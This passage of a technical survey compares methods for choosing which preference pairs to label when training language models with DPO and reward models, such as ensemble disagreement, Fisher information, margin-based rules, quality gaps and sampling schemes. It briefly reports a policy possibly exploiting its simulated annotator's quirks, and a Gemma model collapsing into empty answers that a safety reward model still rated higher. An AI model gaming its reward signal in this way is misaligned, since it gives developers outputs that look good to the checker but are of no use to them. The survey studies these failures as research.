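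With fewer than 20,000 labels, the algorithm matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The win rate is the average probability, over 1,000 prompts not used in training, that the simulated annotator prefers the trained policy's response to the original model's. The policy was a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. The same simulator supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the experiment can't show whether the policy learned to exploit the simulator's quirks.

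### How much of this comes from selection?

The tenfold figure compares two algorithms that differ in several ways:

| Algorithm | Who writes the responses | Which two the annotator compares | Correction against collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Initial policy | Random | No |
| Periodic | Policy retrained every 25,600 labels | Random | No |
| Online | Current policy | Random | Yes |
| Online with selection | Current policy | Highest variance | Yes |

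The last column needs some explanation. According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier online algorithms improve for a while and then get rapidly worse. In their own algorithm, the update to a response's probability is proportional to

$$p-\tfrac12+\epsilon$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability that the response beats the other one in its pair. They train on every pair in both orders, so without $\epsilon$ the two responses' signals would cancel exactly. The small positive $\epsilon$ pushes up both responses slightly, and this was enough to prevent the collapse without lowering the learning rate. It has nothing to do with which pairs people compare.

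The difference between the bottom two rows shows the effect of selection. The online algorithm with random pairs already did much better than offline training, and selection improved on it further. Asghari and colleagues describe both gains as enormous, but they give the tenfold ratio only for the two combined, so it doesn't show that asking about uncertain pairs alone reduces the number of labels by 90%. They say earlier work on active selection and related methods reported gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts.

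Even the comparison between the bottom two rows does not perfectly isolate the effect of selection, because the version with selection also uses a larger main head. Asghari and colleagues say that the larger head did not help the other algorithms. They also tuned each of the four by trial and error.

### The projected thousandfold gain

Asghari and colleagues also project that one million labels would take their algorithm as far as a billion would take offline training. They fit each algorithm's win rate after $n$ labels with the curve

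$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

The win rate is 50% at $n=a$ and approaches 100% as $n$ grows, at a speed set by $b$. Setting the two algorithms' win rates equal gives the number of labels that offline training would need to catch up. The ratio between the label counts is then

$$\text{gain}(n)\;\propto\;n^{\,b_{\text{online}}/b_{\text{offline}}-1}$$

If the gain is 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, the ratio of the two exponents must be about 2.2. The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. The gain at a million labels would be 500 with a ratio of 2.0 and about 230 with a ratio of 1.8.

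The projected thousandfold gain is a long extrapolation, and the evidence for it is much weaker than for the measured tenfold gain. The training set had 200,000 prompts with one label each, so a million labels is five times as many as the experiment could provide, and a billion is 5,000 times as many. The fitted curve also keeps rising towards a 100% win rate, whereas a model of fixed size presumably stops improving at some point. Even a 99% win rate would require a reward gap of about 4.6 over the original model on a typical prompt, because the win rate is an average of Bradley-Terry probabilities.

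### Disagreement against random choice at the same budget

An experiment in *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, November 2026) isolates the value of disagreement more cleanly. It uses disagreement to decide which prompts need an annotator. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each of 20 heads picks the response it scores highest. If the heads mostly pick the same response, the reward model labels a pair itself. If their picks are scattered, an annotator labels a pair. The threshold between the two groups adapts to each batch. The reward model's labels train only the policy, because training the reward model on them would reinforce its errors.

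With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, three runs used about 82,000 annotator labels in total, compared with 192,000 for online DPO with random pairs. Any method that skips prompts uses fewer labels, so this difference proves little by itself. But choosing prompts by disagreement also gave a higher average win rate than choosing the same share of prompts at random, at every label budget the two versions had in common.

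The improvement was less clear when other models judged the responses. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by GPT-4 Turbo, the method scored 11.7% after adjusting for length, against 11.5% for SEA, an earlier ensemble method. Singhal and colleagues don't claim an improvement there. With a Qwen model the difference was larger, 15.3% against 14.2%, and SEA had used 44% more labels. On a harder benchmark, an eight-billion-parameter Llama trained with the method was hard to distinguish from the model it started from.

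They also tried directly excluding pairs where either response was about equally likely to be preferred. Their filter drops a pair if the average entropy of the heads' predictions exceeds 0.6 nats, which for a typical head means a prediction between 29% and 71%. The filter helped only slightly, but the annotator was a reward model that always chose the response it scored higher, so there was no random labeling noise to remove. The filter would also discard many near-ties between different responses, which can be very informative.

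The filter dropped far more pairs soon after it was switched on than later in training. This was because the heads had few labels at first and many of their predictions were close to 50%, not because people's preferences had changed. An individual head's uncertainty can therefore reflect a lack of labels as well as how divided people are, and how well the two can be separated depends on the quality of the ensemble.

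Selection required more computing. The three runs took about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 67 for online DPO, mostly because the policy had to write ten times as many responses. If people were doing the labelling, saving 110,000 labels would be well worth the extra 93 GPU-hours.

### Fisher information in the last layer

Instead of training an ensemble, one can calculate the information from a formula. In *Reviving The Classics*, which appeared at a conference in 2025 as *Active Reward Modeling*, Shen, Sun and Ton treat the last layer of a neural reward model as though it were the whole model. The layer below it supplies the features, so the theory for linear rewards applies. Their selection works like this:

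1. Draw 500 prompts with ten responses each, and keep 20,000 of the 22,500 possible pairs as candidates.
2. Calculate each pair's feature difference $z$ and predicted probability $\hat p$ from the current reward model.
3. Add up the Fisher information of all the candidates to get a matrix $M$.
4. Label the pairs with the highest values of $\hat p(1-\hat p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z$.
5. Retrain the entire reward model, which changes the features, and repeat.

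The score in step 4 is the rate at which the determinant of $M$ would grow if a pair were given more weight. Using this score avoids an intractable search over all possible batches. But the rule scores each pair separately, so a batch can include two almost identical pairs. This may be why smaller batches worked better in the experiments, which tried sizes from 125 to 1,000. A second version of the rule also adds the information from earlier labels to $M$, to avoid collecting new labels that repeat it.

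Shen and colleagues compared the two Fisher rules with random selection and five other rules, using responses from three language models to prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They measured how well the reward model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt, and how good the response it scored highest was. The Fisher rules did best and varied least between runs. Pairing responses to different prompts improved the results further.

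Two of the losing rules each use half of the formula. One ignores the features and picks the pairs with predictions closest to 50%, while the other maximises the determinant of the feature differences without using the predictions. Because the full formula beat both, the experiment is good evidence that a useful pair needs both responses that differ and an uncertain outcome.

BatchBALD, a version of BALD for choosing whole batches, also did worse, though it targets nearly the same quantity as the Fisher rules. As in *RewardUQ*, the method of estimating uncertainty seems to matter a lot.

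D-optimal design did less well in Zhao and Jun's experiment, where it led early and then improved little. Some of the difference may be because Zhao and Jun kept the features frozen, whereas Shen and colleagues retrained the layers that produce them after every batch. Both experiments used fixed representations from a language model as input, and Shen and colleagues warn that their method depends on these being informative. They again used a reward model as the annotator and did not train a policy on the result.

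### Too many questions about the same prompt

The pairs that an ensemble's heads disagree about most can also be redundant. If the heads disagree about one pair of summaries of a Reddit post, they probably disagree about other summaries of the same post too. A developer who labels many pairs between updates may then collect several labels that provide much the same information. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) shows this redundancy in the Reddit comparisons that Gleave and Irving also used, which cover only about 14,000 distinct prompts, or between six and seven comparisons per prompt. In batches chosen by BALD alone, only about 70% of the prompts were distinct.

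Their method, BAL-PM, adds a term that rewards unfamiliar prompts. It picks the pair with the highest value of

$$I(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\Big[\log D(x)-\frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\Big]$$

Here $I$ is the information measure above, and $\beta$ is a weight unrelated to the KL penalty. $D(x)$ is large if the prompt has few close neighbours among all available prompts in a language model's $d$-dimensional embedding space. $n(x)$ is the number of prompts already chosen within that neighbourhood, and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. The first chosen neighbour lowers the bracketed term by $1/d$, the second by $1/(2d)$ and the third by $1/(3d)$.

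Updating the count takes little compute, so the algorithm does it after every choice within a batch, but the ensemble's estimates stay fixed until the labels arrive. Nearly every batch then consisted entirely of distinct prompts.

On held-out Reddit comparisons, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict people's choices equally well. On summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data, the saving was 68%. BALD alone was no better than random selection on the Reddit data, though it helped on the news data. The saving on Reddit was almost the same when Melo and colleagues replaced their seven-billion-parameter language model with models of 70 and 140 billion parameters.

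This is some of the best evidence for selection, because the labels came from real people and the comparison with random selection changed only how pairs were chosen. However, it covers only the accuracy of the reward model, since Melo and colleagues did not train a policy. They could also choose only among pairs someone had already collected. They warn that the extra term may favour nonsensical prompts if these lie far from everything else.

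Redundant prompts do not fully explain the earlier failure. Gleave and Irving chose each comparison from sixteen random ones, which allowed far fewer duplicates than choosing a batch from the whole pool. Their own explanation, that the ensemble members were too similar, still seems at least as plausible. Redundancy among prompts also cannot arise in the same form in Asghari and colleagues' experiment, where every prompt is new and gets a single label.

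### Using the policy's own gradients

The methods so far need a separate reward model, which DPO does not have. Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveDPO*, use the policy itself. They take the reward $r_\theta$ that DPO implies for each response, and its gradient $\nabla r_\theta$ shows how each of the policy's parameters $\theta$ affects it. The rule picks the pair that maximises

$$\sqrt{u^\top V^{-1}u},\qquad u=\nabla r_\theta(x,y_1)-\nabla r_\theta(x,y_2)$$

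where $V$ is the sum of $uu^\top$ over the pairs chosen so far. A label on a pair moves the policy along $u$, so the rule favours directions that earlier labels did not cover, and near-copies score low. In effect this is the design of Guo, Dy and colleagues with gradients in place of fixed features, and it leaves out $p(1-p)$ in the same way.

A gradient has as many entries as the model has trainable parameters, so $V$ would be too large to handle. Lin and colleagues train only a small set of added parameters and compress their gradients to 8,192 numbers by random projection. Larger projections brought no improvement. They also rescale all gradients to the same magnitude, because longer responses tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short answers. Rescaling helped on long-form questions and made little difference on summaries, whose lengths vary less.

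A proven bound on the error of the predicted gap supports the rule, but it applies to very wide, fully connected networks. Extending it to transformers, the networks used in language models, would require a result that nobody has proved yet.

In each round of the experiments, the algorithm chose 50 of 3,000 pairs for labeling. On two tasks and three models with two to seven billion parameters, policies trained on these pairs generally earned higher rewards than those trained on random pairs or on pairs chosen by two earlier methods. APO, one of the earlier methods, kept using responses from the original model while the others got new ones each round, so the comparison with APO exaggerates the benefit of the selection rule. A reward model both labeled the pairs and graded the results.

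The other earlier method, APLP, favours pairs with a large implicit margin. It did well on Gemma but did worse than random selection on Llama 2, and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) reports little benefit from the same kind of rule in newer models. Lin and colleagues suggest that choosing large-margin pairs helps early on, when the policy often ranks them incorrectly, but later mostly selects pairs the policy already ranks correctly.

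The best pairs may also differ between policies. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Gemma on different examples, then trained both on each of three sets of comparisons. The set that produced the highest win rate for one copy produced the lowest for the other. If this holds more widely, a public dataset chosen for one model could be a poor choice for another.

The advantage over random selection varied. On Reddit summaries with Llama 2, the largest of the three models, the methods performed almost equally well by the last round. Lin and colleagues say that selection methods tend to perform more alike on larger models, and they expect the same on very noisy data. Melo and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for larger models, since they found a steady saving in labels at up to 140 billion parameters, but they measured the reward model and not the policy.

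## Should the two responses be close in quality or far apart?

Experiments have supported both answers. In 2024, one group got its best policies by labelling pairs that the current policy scored almost equally, and another by labelling pairs that it scored far apart. Newer work favours responses that differ widely in quality, while Zhao and Jun want reward models that capture fine distinctions. Much of the conflict comes from confusing the true reward gap with the implicit margin, which is the policy's estimate of that gap.

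### The case for small margins

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already been through one round of DPO. The model wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt. The researchers compared three ways of choosing one pair per prompt to label before another round of DPO: the pair with the smallest implicit margin, the pair with the largest, or a random pair. Training on the smallest-margin pairs produced the best policies, training on the largest-margin pairs produced the worst, and random pairs fell in between.

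They also tested which prompts to label when each prompt has only one random pair of responses. A policy trained on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins got clearly worse when they added the other 5,000. A policy trained on the 15,000 pairs with the largest margins got clearly better when they added the other 5,000. Over three rounds of 5,000 labels each (they also tried uneven rounds), labeling the pairs with the smallest margins kept improving the policy, while labeling random pairs improved it at first and then made it worse.

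This result is weak evidence for choosing near-ties, because the implicit margin hardly predicted which response was better. The policy's order matched the label 55% of the time on the smallest-margin pair for each prompt, and 63% on the largest-margin pair. Many of the small-margin pairs could therefore have had a wide gap in quality that the policy had not yet learned. The labels also came from a reward model, PairRM, so close pairs did not get the erratic labels that people would have given them. Yang and colleagues note that they ignored how much harder some pairs are for annotators to judge.

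### Large margins as a search for mistakes

The opposite rule comes from Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*. Because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy orders wrongly with great confidence, they reasoned that labels on large-margin pairs would find these mistakes. Their method chooses among prompts, not among several responses to one prompt:

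1. Draw 2,048 or 4,000 prompts, depending on the task, and have the current policy write two responses to each.
2. Send the 128 pairs with the largest implicit margins to the annotator, in this case GPT-4.
3. Retrain the policy from its original weights on all the labels so far, and repeat.

The policies were small even for the time, with about 800 million parameters. When they completed film reviews, the rule's lead over random selection fell from six percentage points after 256 labels to two after 768. When they summarized Reddit posts, the lead grew from one point after 256 labels to four after 512. The first batch brought no clear benefit on either task, as expected when every implicit margin is still zero.

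Muldrew and colleagues found many confident mistakes among the selected pairs. But the rule also selects pairs that the policy confidently orders correctly, and DPO gives those very little weight. With a margin of 2, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 if the policy is wrong and 0.12 if it is right. A pair with no margin always gets 0.50, so the large-margin pairs have a higher average weight only if the policy is wrong more than half the time. Yang and colleagues observed a 37% error rate for their largest margins. At that rate, pairs with a margin of 2 would have an average weight of 0.40.

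### Learning from two weak responses

More recent arguments for wide gaps concern actual quality. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that a model can improve by learning to prefer one response to another, even when both are worse than what it would write itself. The difference between the two responses (the delta) indicates the direction in which the model should change.

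The first demonstration used a trivial measure of quality, the number of bold section headings. A Llama model with three billion parameters used 5.9 headings per answer on average. Fine-tuning it to imitate answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81. The model had learned to add headings but not when to stop, and it was turning almost every word into a heading. Training it with the preference reversed lowered the average to 1.1.

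The realistic test used Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters. Its developers had built their comparisons from the responses of much stronger models, and having GPT-4o score these responses cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues replaced these responses and scores with responses from two small Qwen models, always counting the 3-billion-parameter model's response as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The larger Qwen model scores only 57.5. According to Melikidze and colleagues, the developers of two recent open models, SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, have used this method. Karouzos and colleagues measured narrowing in Olmo 3.

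Geng and colleagues tested how wide the gap should be by building 21 datasets, one for every pairing of seven Qwen models, and having GPT-4o score samples of the responses from 1 to 5. The benefit of training Tülu on a dataset grew with the average gap up to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Two datasets made Tülu worse. They paired responses from the largest Qwen model (72 billion parameters) with those from the 32 and 14 billion models, so both responses were usually far better than Tülu's own. During training, Tülu became less likely to produce either response. The researchers suspect that it was unlearning good behaviour, but they leave the question open.

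They also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a direction in the space of weights, and its skill $\alpha$ is the cosine of its angle to the true direction. Training pushes the student towards the better teacher and away from the worse one. The difference between the teachers always points partly towards the truth, however bad both of them are. The student can improve if

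$$(\alpha_{\text{better}}-\alpha_{\text{worse}})\,(1-\alpha_{\text{student}}^2)\;>\;\alpha_{\text{student}}\,\omega$$

where $\omega$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. With many weights, such errors are nearly at right angles to each other and $\omega$ is usually tiny. The left side also shrinks as the student gets better. The same two teachers give a student with a skill of 0.9 only a quarter of the signal that they give one with a skill of 0.5.

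### Finding wide gaps with a reward model

Pairing a large model with a small one doesn't take into account what the two models wrote for a particular prompt. Melikidze and colleagues instead look for the widest quality gap among responses from 30 models. They use an ensemble of 20 reward heads to estimate a lower and an upper bound on each response's score. Their DeltaUCB method picks the pair with the largest gap these bounds allow. They also propose Double Reversed Thompson Sampling (DRTS), which draws a random score for each response from between its bounds and picks the highest-scoring response, then draws new scores and picks the lowest-scoring one. The randomness makes the selection more varied.

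They compared these rules with seven others. A large Qwen model supplied the labels by scoring responses from 1 to 5, so one can set the average gap in each dataset beside the results:

| Method | Pair it selects | Average gap | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | A likely best response and its closest rival | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Double Thompson Sampling | Two likely best responses | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
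| InfoMax | The most uncertain outcome | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random responses, and one of the others | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Random | Any two | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| DeltaQwen | Large Qwen model over small one | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DRTS | Sampled best and sampled worst | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
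| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30, after scoring every one | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |

The four datasets with the widest quality gaps gave by far the best policies, though widening the gap beyond DeltaQwen's brought no further benefit. The first two methods, which come from the literature on dueling bandits, found excellent responses, as intended, but the second response in each pair was nearly as good as the first.

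Melikidze and colleagues report that policies trained with DPO performed as well or better with as little as one-sixth of the labels. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB beat policies trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random, by the UltraFeedback method or by the dueling-bandit methods. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 pairs to match the full dataset without active selection.

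The advantage is probably smaller than it appears in the table. The researchers chose the settings for their two rules from a dozen combinations, using results on the same benchmarks, while random selection has no settings to tune. When they repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average policy gain was 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than double the gain from random pairs. The reward model gains averaged 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random selection's 0.278. This may be because the best settings differ between policies and reward models, and the repeats may have used the policy settings.

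The advantage also depends on training with DPO. With SimPO, a variant that needs no reference policy and divides each response's log-probability by its length, the gain was 0.166 for random pairs, 0.175 for DeltaUCB and 0.181 for DRTS. Repeated SimPO runs varied by about 0.015, so these differences are weak evidence that selection helps. All three gains are larger than the best one with DPO, so switching from DPO to SimPO improved the policy more than choosing better pairs did. But random pairs needed a large dataset to reach this level, so a developer with few labels could still benefit from selection.

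### Random pairs in newer models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (April 2026) reports the most sceptical result. It tests a rule like the one Muldrew and colleagues proposed. The rule first picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are least predictable, then labels the pairs with the largest implicit margins. The researchers compared it with random pairs in online DPO, using four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instruction tasks. The judges that supplied the labels ranged from a weak reward model to GPT-5, and the researchers ran each version three times.

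Random sampling had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, task and judge, though many of the differences are small. With the best judges, it was ahead every time. When the full GPT-5 labelled the pairs for the largest model, the policy trained on random pairs beat its starting point 54.7% of the time. The one trained on selected pairs did so 49.0% of the time, which is no improvement. Selection also lengthened each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy from 9 seconds to 181. A developer using human labels might accept that delay, but only if selection produced a better policy.

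The large-margin rule did sometimes prevent a collapse. In one run, Gemma-2B was trained for harmlessness on the scores of a safety reward model. After 300 steps, 15 of its 16 test answers were empty, and after 500 all of them were, yet the reward model still scored these answers above the original ones more than 70% of the time. The researchers therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. For Gemma-2B on the harmlessness task, random selection lowered average accuracy by 9.6 points with the safety reward model and 12.4 with the weak one, while the large-margin rule barely lowered it with either.

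This protection was unreliable. On general instructions with a stronger reward model, Gemma-2B lost more than nine points under both methods. With the weak reward model on the same task, Llama-3.2-3B lost nine points under the large-margin rule and none under random selection. Each version had three runs, so a single bad run can produce differences this large. Collapses in the random runs also explain some of the rule's higher win rates. In six of the ten combinations where the rule had the higher win rate, the random runs had lost a lot of accuracy on average.

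*Random Is Hard to Beat* attributes the result to the knowledge modern models have from pretraining, and to candidate responses so informative that any choice among them works. The experiment doesn't isolate either cause. It also tests only one selection rule, which the researchers list as a limitation, along with the size of the models. Yang and colleagues had already found that pairs with the largest implicit margins do worse than random pairs. The new result extends that finding to newer models, but the experiment didn't test small margins, ensembles or wide gaps in actual quality.

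### True gap and implicit margin

A short calculation brings most of these findings together. Suppose that the true reward gap in favour of the first response is $g$ and the implicit margin is $m$. The annotator prefers the first response with probability $\sigma(g)$, in which case DPO pushes the margin up with strength $1-\sigma(m)$. Otherwise it pushes the margin down with strength $\sigma(m)$. The average push is

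$$\sigma(g)\,[1-\sigma(m)]-[1-\sigma(g)]\,\sigma(m)=\sigma(g)-\sigma(m)$$

| True gap | Implicit margin | Average push | State of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Rightly indifferent |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | Already correct |
| 3 | 0 | 0.45 | Has not learned the difference |
| 3 | −3 | 0.91 | Confidently wrong |

Selecting pairs with small implicit margins finds pairs from the first and third rows and avoids the second. Selecting large margins finds pairs from the second and fourth, and whether this helps depends on how often the policy is wrong. Selecting large true gaps in quality avoids the first row and, early in training, when margins are near zero, mostly finds pairs from the third. On this account, the best pairs have both a large true gap and a small implicit margin, and each camp has been selecting for only one of the two.

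Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, tested almost exactly this. They scored each pair in an existing dataset by

$$|\text{gap according to a reward model}|-|\text{implicit margin}|$$

and trained on the 40% with the highest scores. (They used SimPO's version of the implicit margin, because DPO's is zero before training.) With both a Llama and a Gemma model, the combined score did better than either half alone. It also beat a random 40%, by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 after adjusting for length, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on a harder benchmark.

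This is the best-tested explanation of the conflict, but it does not yet give a developer a way to collect fewer labels. Huang and colleagues filtered pairs that a reward model had already scored. A developer choosing which pairs to label does not know the true quality gap and would have to predict it, as DeltaUCB does.

Their experiment also casts doubt on the search for confident mistakes, because some of what looks like a mistake by the policy is a mistake in the label. They tried a version of the score that keeps the sign of the implicit margin, which ranks highest the pairs where the policy strongly disagrees with the label. GPT-4 agreed with the labels on these pairs noticeably less often than on the pairs the other score selected. In one example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the right one, while the policy scored the right one 5.5 points higher. DPO gives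 such mislabeled pairs the most weight.

*Less is More* (2025) confirms that the two quantities are only loosely related. Pairs with a high implicit margin had widely varying gaps under an external reward model, some of them strongly negative. Implicit margins from models with one and three billion parameters, however, agreed closely. The paper's selection method gives low priority to a pair if any of its margin estimates, including the implicit one, is small. The apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues arises because the implicit margins come from different models. *Less is More* uses small models trained on a sample of the labels to get a second estimate of the true gap, while Huang and colleagues use the policy they are about to train to see what it still has to learn.

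### Buying a label or training on a pair

A pair can be very useful for training even if its label isn't worth paying for. If 95% of annotators would prefer the large model's answer, the developer can guess the label, and a person's judgement adds little. Geng and colleagues bought no labels and assumed that the larger model's answer was better. When GPT-4o relabelled their best dataset, it agreed with that assumption on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, about the same as the 63.4 from the free labels, even though nearly a fifth of the labels had changed.

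This suggests using wide-gap pairs with assumed labels to train the policy, and saving human judgement for pairs whose order is uncertain. AERO does something similar by using the reward model to label prompts on which the model's heads agree. But the assumption that larger models write better answers is safe only on familiar tasks. In an unusual domain, the developer may need to buy human labels just to find out which responses are bad.

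The contrast between DeltaQwen and InfoMax suggests a related explanation, that wide quality gaps are better for training policies and uncertain pairs are better for training reward models. The other methods that Melikidze and colleagues compared give it little support. The two with the smallest gaps were worse than random for both purposes. They paired only excellent responses with each other, so the reward model was trained on few bad ones. DeltaUCB and DRTS had even wider gaps than DeltaQwen but didn't damage the reward model as DeltaQwen did.

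### Noise, near-copies and the starting model

Melikidze and colleagues argue that wide gaps help because their labels are less noisy. This is plausible for human annotators, who often disagree about close pairs, but models or rules of thumb supplied the labels in all of these experiments. Geng and colleagues' relabelling shows that DPO tolerates a fair number of wrong labels when the gap is usually wide, but it doesn't show how DPO would handle the same number on close pairs. Noise also need not be a strong objection to choosing pairs with small implicit margins, because people would find many of them easy to judge if the margin is only weakly related to the true gap.

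Near-copies are a more serious problem for that rule. The policy gives two almost identical responses almost the same probability, and so does the reference policy, so the implicit margin is close to zero whatever the policy has learned. The rule could therefore waste labels on near-copies, as uncertainty sampling did in Zhao and Jun's artificial test. Yang and colleagues got good results despite this risk. Their statistics don't show how many of the selected pairs were near-copies, but after only one round of DPO, the policy may still have written fairly varied responses. A developer who wants small margins late in training should at least require the two responses to differ.

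The starting model could also matter. Yang and colleagues suggest that large margins worked for Muldrew and colleagues because training began from a model with no preference training and used very few labels, so many confident predictions were still wrong. Lin and colleagues offer much the same explanation for their own mixed results. Neither group tested the same selection rule on models with and without preference training. The results from Muldrew and colleagues only partly fit the explanation. As labels accumulated, the advantage of large margins faded on film reviews, as expected, but grew on Reddit summaries.

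Choosing pairs with wide gaps in quality gave good results only when the available responses varied widely in quality. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted DRTS to the 15 largest of their 30 models, the policy gain fell from 0.112 to 0.017. With the five largest and five smallest models, it was 0.090. A narrowed policy that writes every response itself is probably closer to the 15-model case. If its sixteen answers are all about equally good, no selection rule can find a wide gap among them.

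## Where should the responses come from once the policy has narrowed?

No selection rule can help much if all sixteen responses are near-copies, so the developer needs better candidates. They can draw more responses, sample from an altered version of the policy, bring in another model, or compare responses to different prompts.

### Drawing more responses

Generating a response usually costs much less than having a person judge one, so the obvious remedy is to oversample, generating many more responses than anyone will label. In the earlier four-response example, where response A ends up with probability 0.9, sixteen draws include at least one other response with probability $1-0.9^{16}$, or 81%.

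Rarer responses take many more draws to appear. Response D has a probability of 0.01, so sixteen draws include it only 15% of the time, and it takes 230 draws to have a 90% chance of seeing it. If the policy gives its most likely response a probability of 99.9999%, sixteen draws contain an alternative for about one prompt in 62,500. Many samplers also exclude unlikely tokens. Asghari and colleagues sample only from the five most likely tokens at each step, so a response that needs any other token never appears, however many responses they draw.

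With a large pool, the developer must pick two responses before anyone has labelled them. Jinnai and Honda (2024), in *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, do this without a reward model. Their method, AEPO, generates up to 128 responses to each prompt and picks the pair with the highest value of

$$\bar u(y_1)+\bar u(y_2)-\lambda\,u(y_1,y_2)$$

Here $u$ is the similarity between two responses' embeddings, and $\bar u(y)$ is the sum of $y$'s similarities to the other responses, divided by the size of the pool. The first two terms favour typical responses, and the last penalises similarity within the pair. The 2024 version treats typicality as a sign of quality. The published version, *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (Jinnai and Honda, 2025), calls it only representativeness.

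They trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO on one pair per prompt. A reward model supplied the labels, and two others, Eurus and PairRM, compared the result with the starting model:

| Pairs | Win rate according to Eurus | Win rate according to PairRM |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 57.1% | 55.5% |
| $\lambda=0$ (typical responses only) | 55.3% | 54.9% |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 60.3% | 56.4% |
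| $\lambda=1$ | 60.3% | 57.0% |
| $\lambda=2$ | 59.8% | 57.4% |

The rule did worse than random pairs without the diversity term, presumably because the two most typical responses tend to be near-copies. With the term, the gain was about three points according to one judge and one or two according to the other. Training on the best and worst of all 128 responses to each prompt did better still, at 67.3% according to Eurus, but scoring them all took 64 times as much labelling.

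The Mistral model wrote these responses before any preference training, so its pool was probably still varied. A narrowed pool needs a larger $\lambda$. Suppose fifteen of sixteen responses are near-copies and one is different. From the formula, the rule picks the different one only if $\lambda$ exceeds 14/16, or 0.875, no matter how different it is. With $\lambda=0.5$, which did well in the experiment, the developer would pay for a comparison of two near-copies. But a very large $\lambda$ could lead the rule to pick gibberish, since gibberish resembles nothing else in the pool.

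### Raising the temperature

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales, so temperatures above 1 give unlikely tokens a better chance. In the four-response example, applying a temperature of 2 to whole responses would lower A's probability from 90% to 65% and raise D's from 1% to 7%. But real samplers apply temperature token by token, and a few badly chosen tokens can ruin a long response.

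Slocum and colleagues measured this trade-off on problems with checkable answers. Policies sampled at higher temperatures were less accurate than standard DPO on a single attempt, but some overtook it with many attempts per problem, partly because their answers were less repetitive. When the temperature was too high, quality fell so far that the policies never caught up.

The useful range of sampling temperatures for preference training may be narrow. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) reports results from three rounds of DPO on models with two and seven billion parameters. Below a minimum temperature, which differed between models, repeated responses were too similar to form pairs. Above about 0.9, the smaller model did better at lower temperatures, where the rejected responses were harder to tell from the preferred ones. The best setting was therefore just above the minimum,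 which presumably rises as the policy narrows.

### PILAF

A temperature flattens the policy without regard to what training has changed. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, use that change to decide where to sample. Take DPO's implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, and define two altered policies:

$$\pi^+(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)},\qquad \pi^-(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\hat r(x,y)}$$

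Substituting the implicit reward gives $\pi^+\propto\pi^{1+\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta}$ and $\pi^-\propto\pi^{1-\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}$. So $\pi^+$ goes further in the direction that training has already taken, away from the reference policy, and $\pi^-$ goes part of the way back. Each round of PILAF then works like this:

1. For half the prompts, chosen at random, draw two responses from the current policy as usual.
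2. For the other half, draw one response from $\pi^+$ and one from $\pi^-$.
3. Have an annotator label every pair, and update the policy with DPO.

To sample from $\pi^+$, the developer runs both models on the text so far and combines their logits (the scores used to compute next-token probabilities) as $(1+\beta)h-\beta h_{\text{ref}}$. For $\pi^-$, the combination is $(1-\beta)h+\beta h_{\text{ref}}$. This method assumes that the implicit reward formula also holds for unfinished responses. Because the altered policies need two models, generating a pair takes three units of compute on average instead of two, but the number of labels stays the same.

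The reason for mixing the two kinds of pair comes from a mismatch in DPO. As the last section showed, a pair with true gap $g$ and implicit margin $m$ pushes the margin by $\sigma(g)-\sigma(m)$ on average. But the developer wants to maximise the true reward minus the KL penalty, and the gradient of that objective weights each pair by $g-m$. When the two are close,

$$\sigma(g)-\sigma(m)\approx\sigma'(m)\,(g-m)$$

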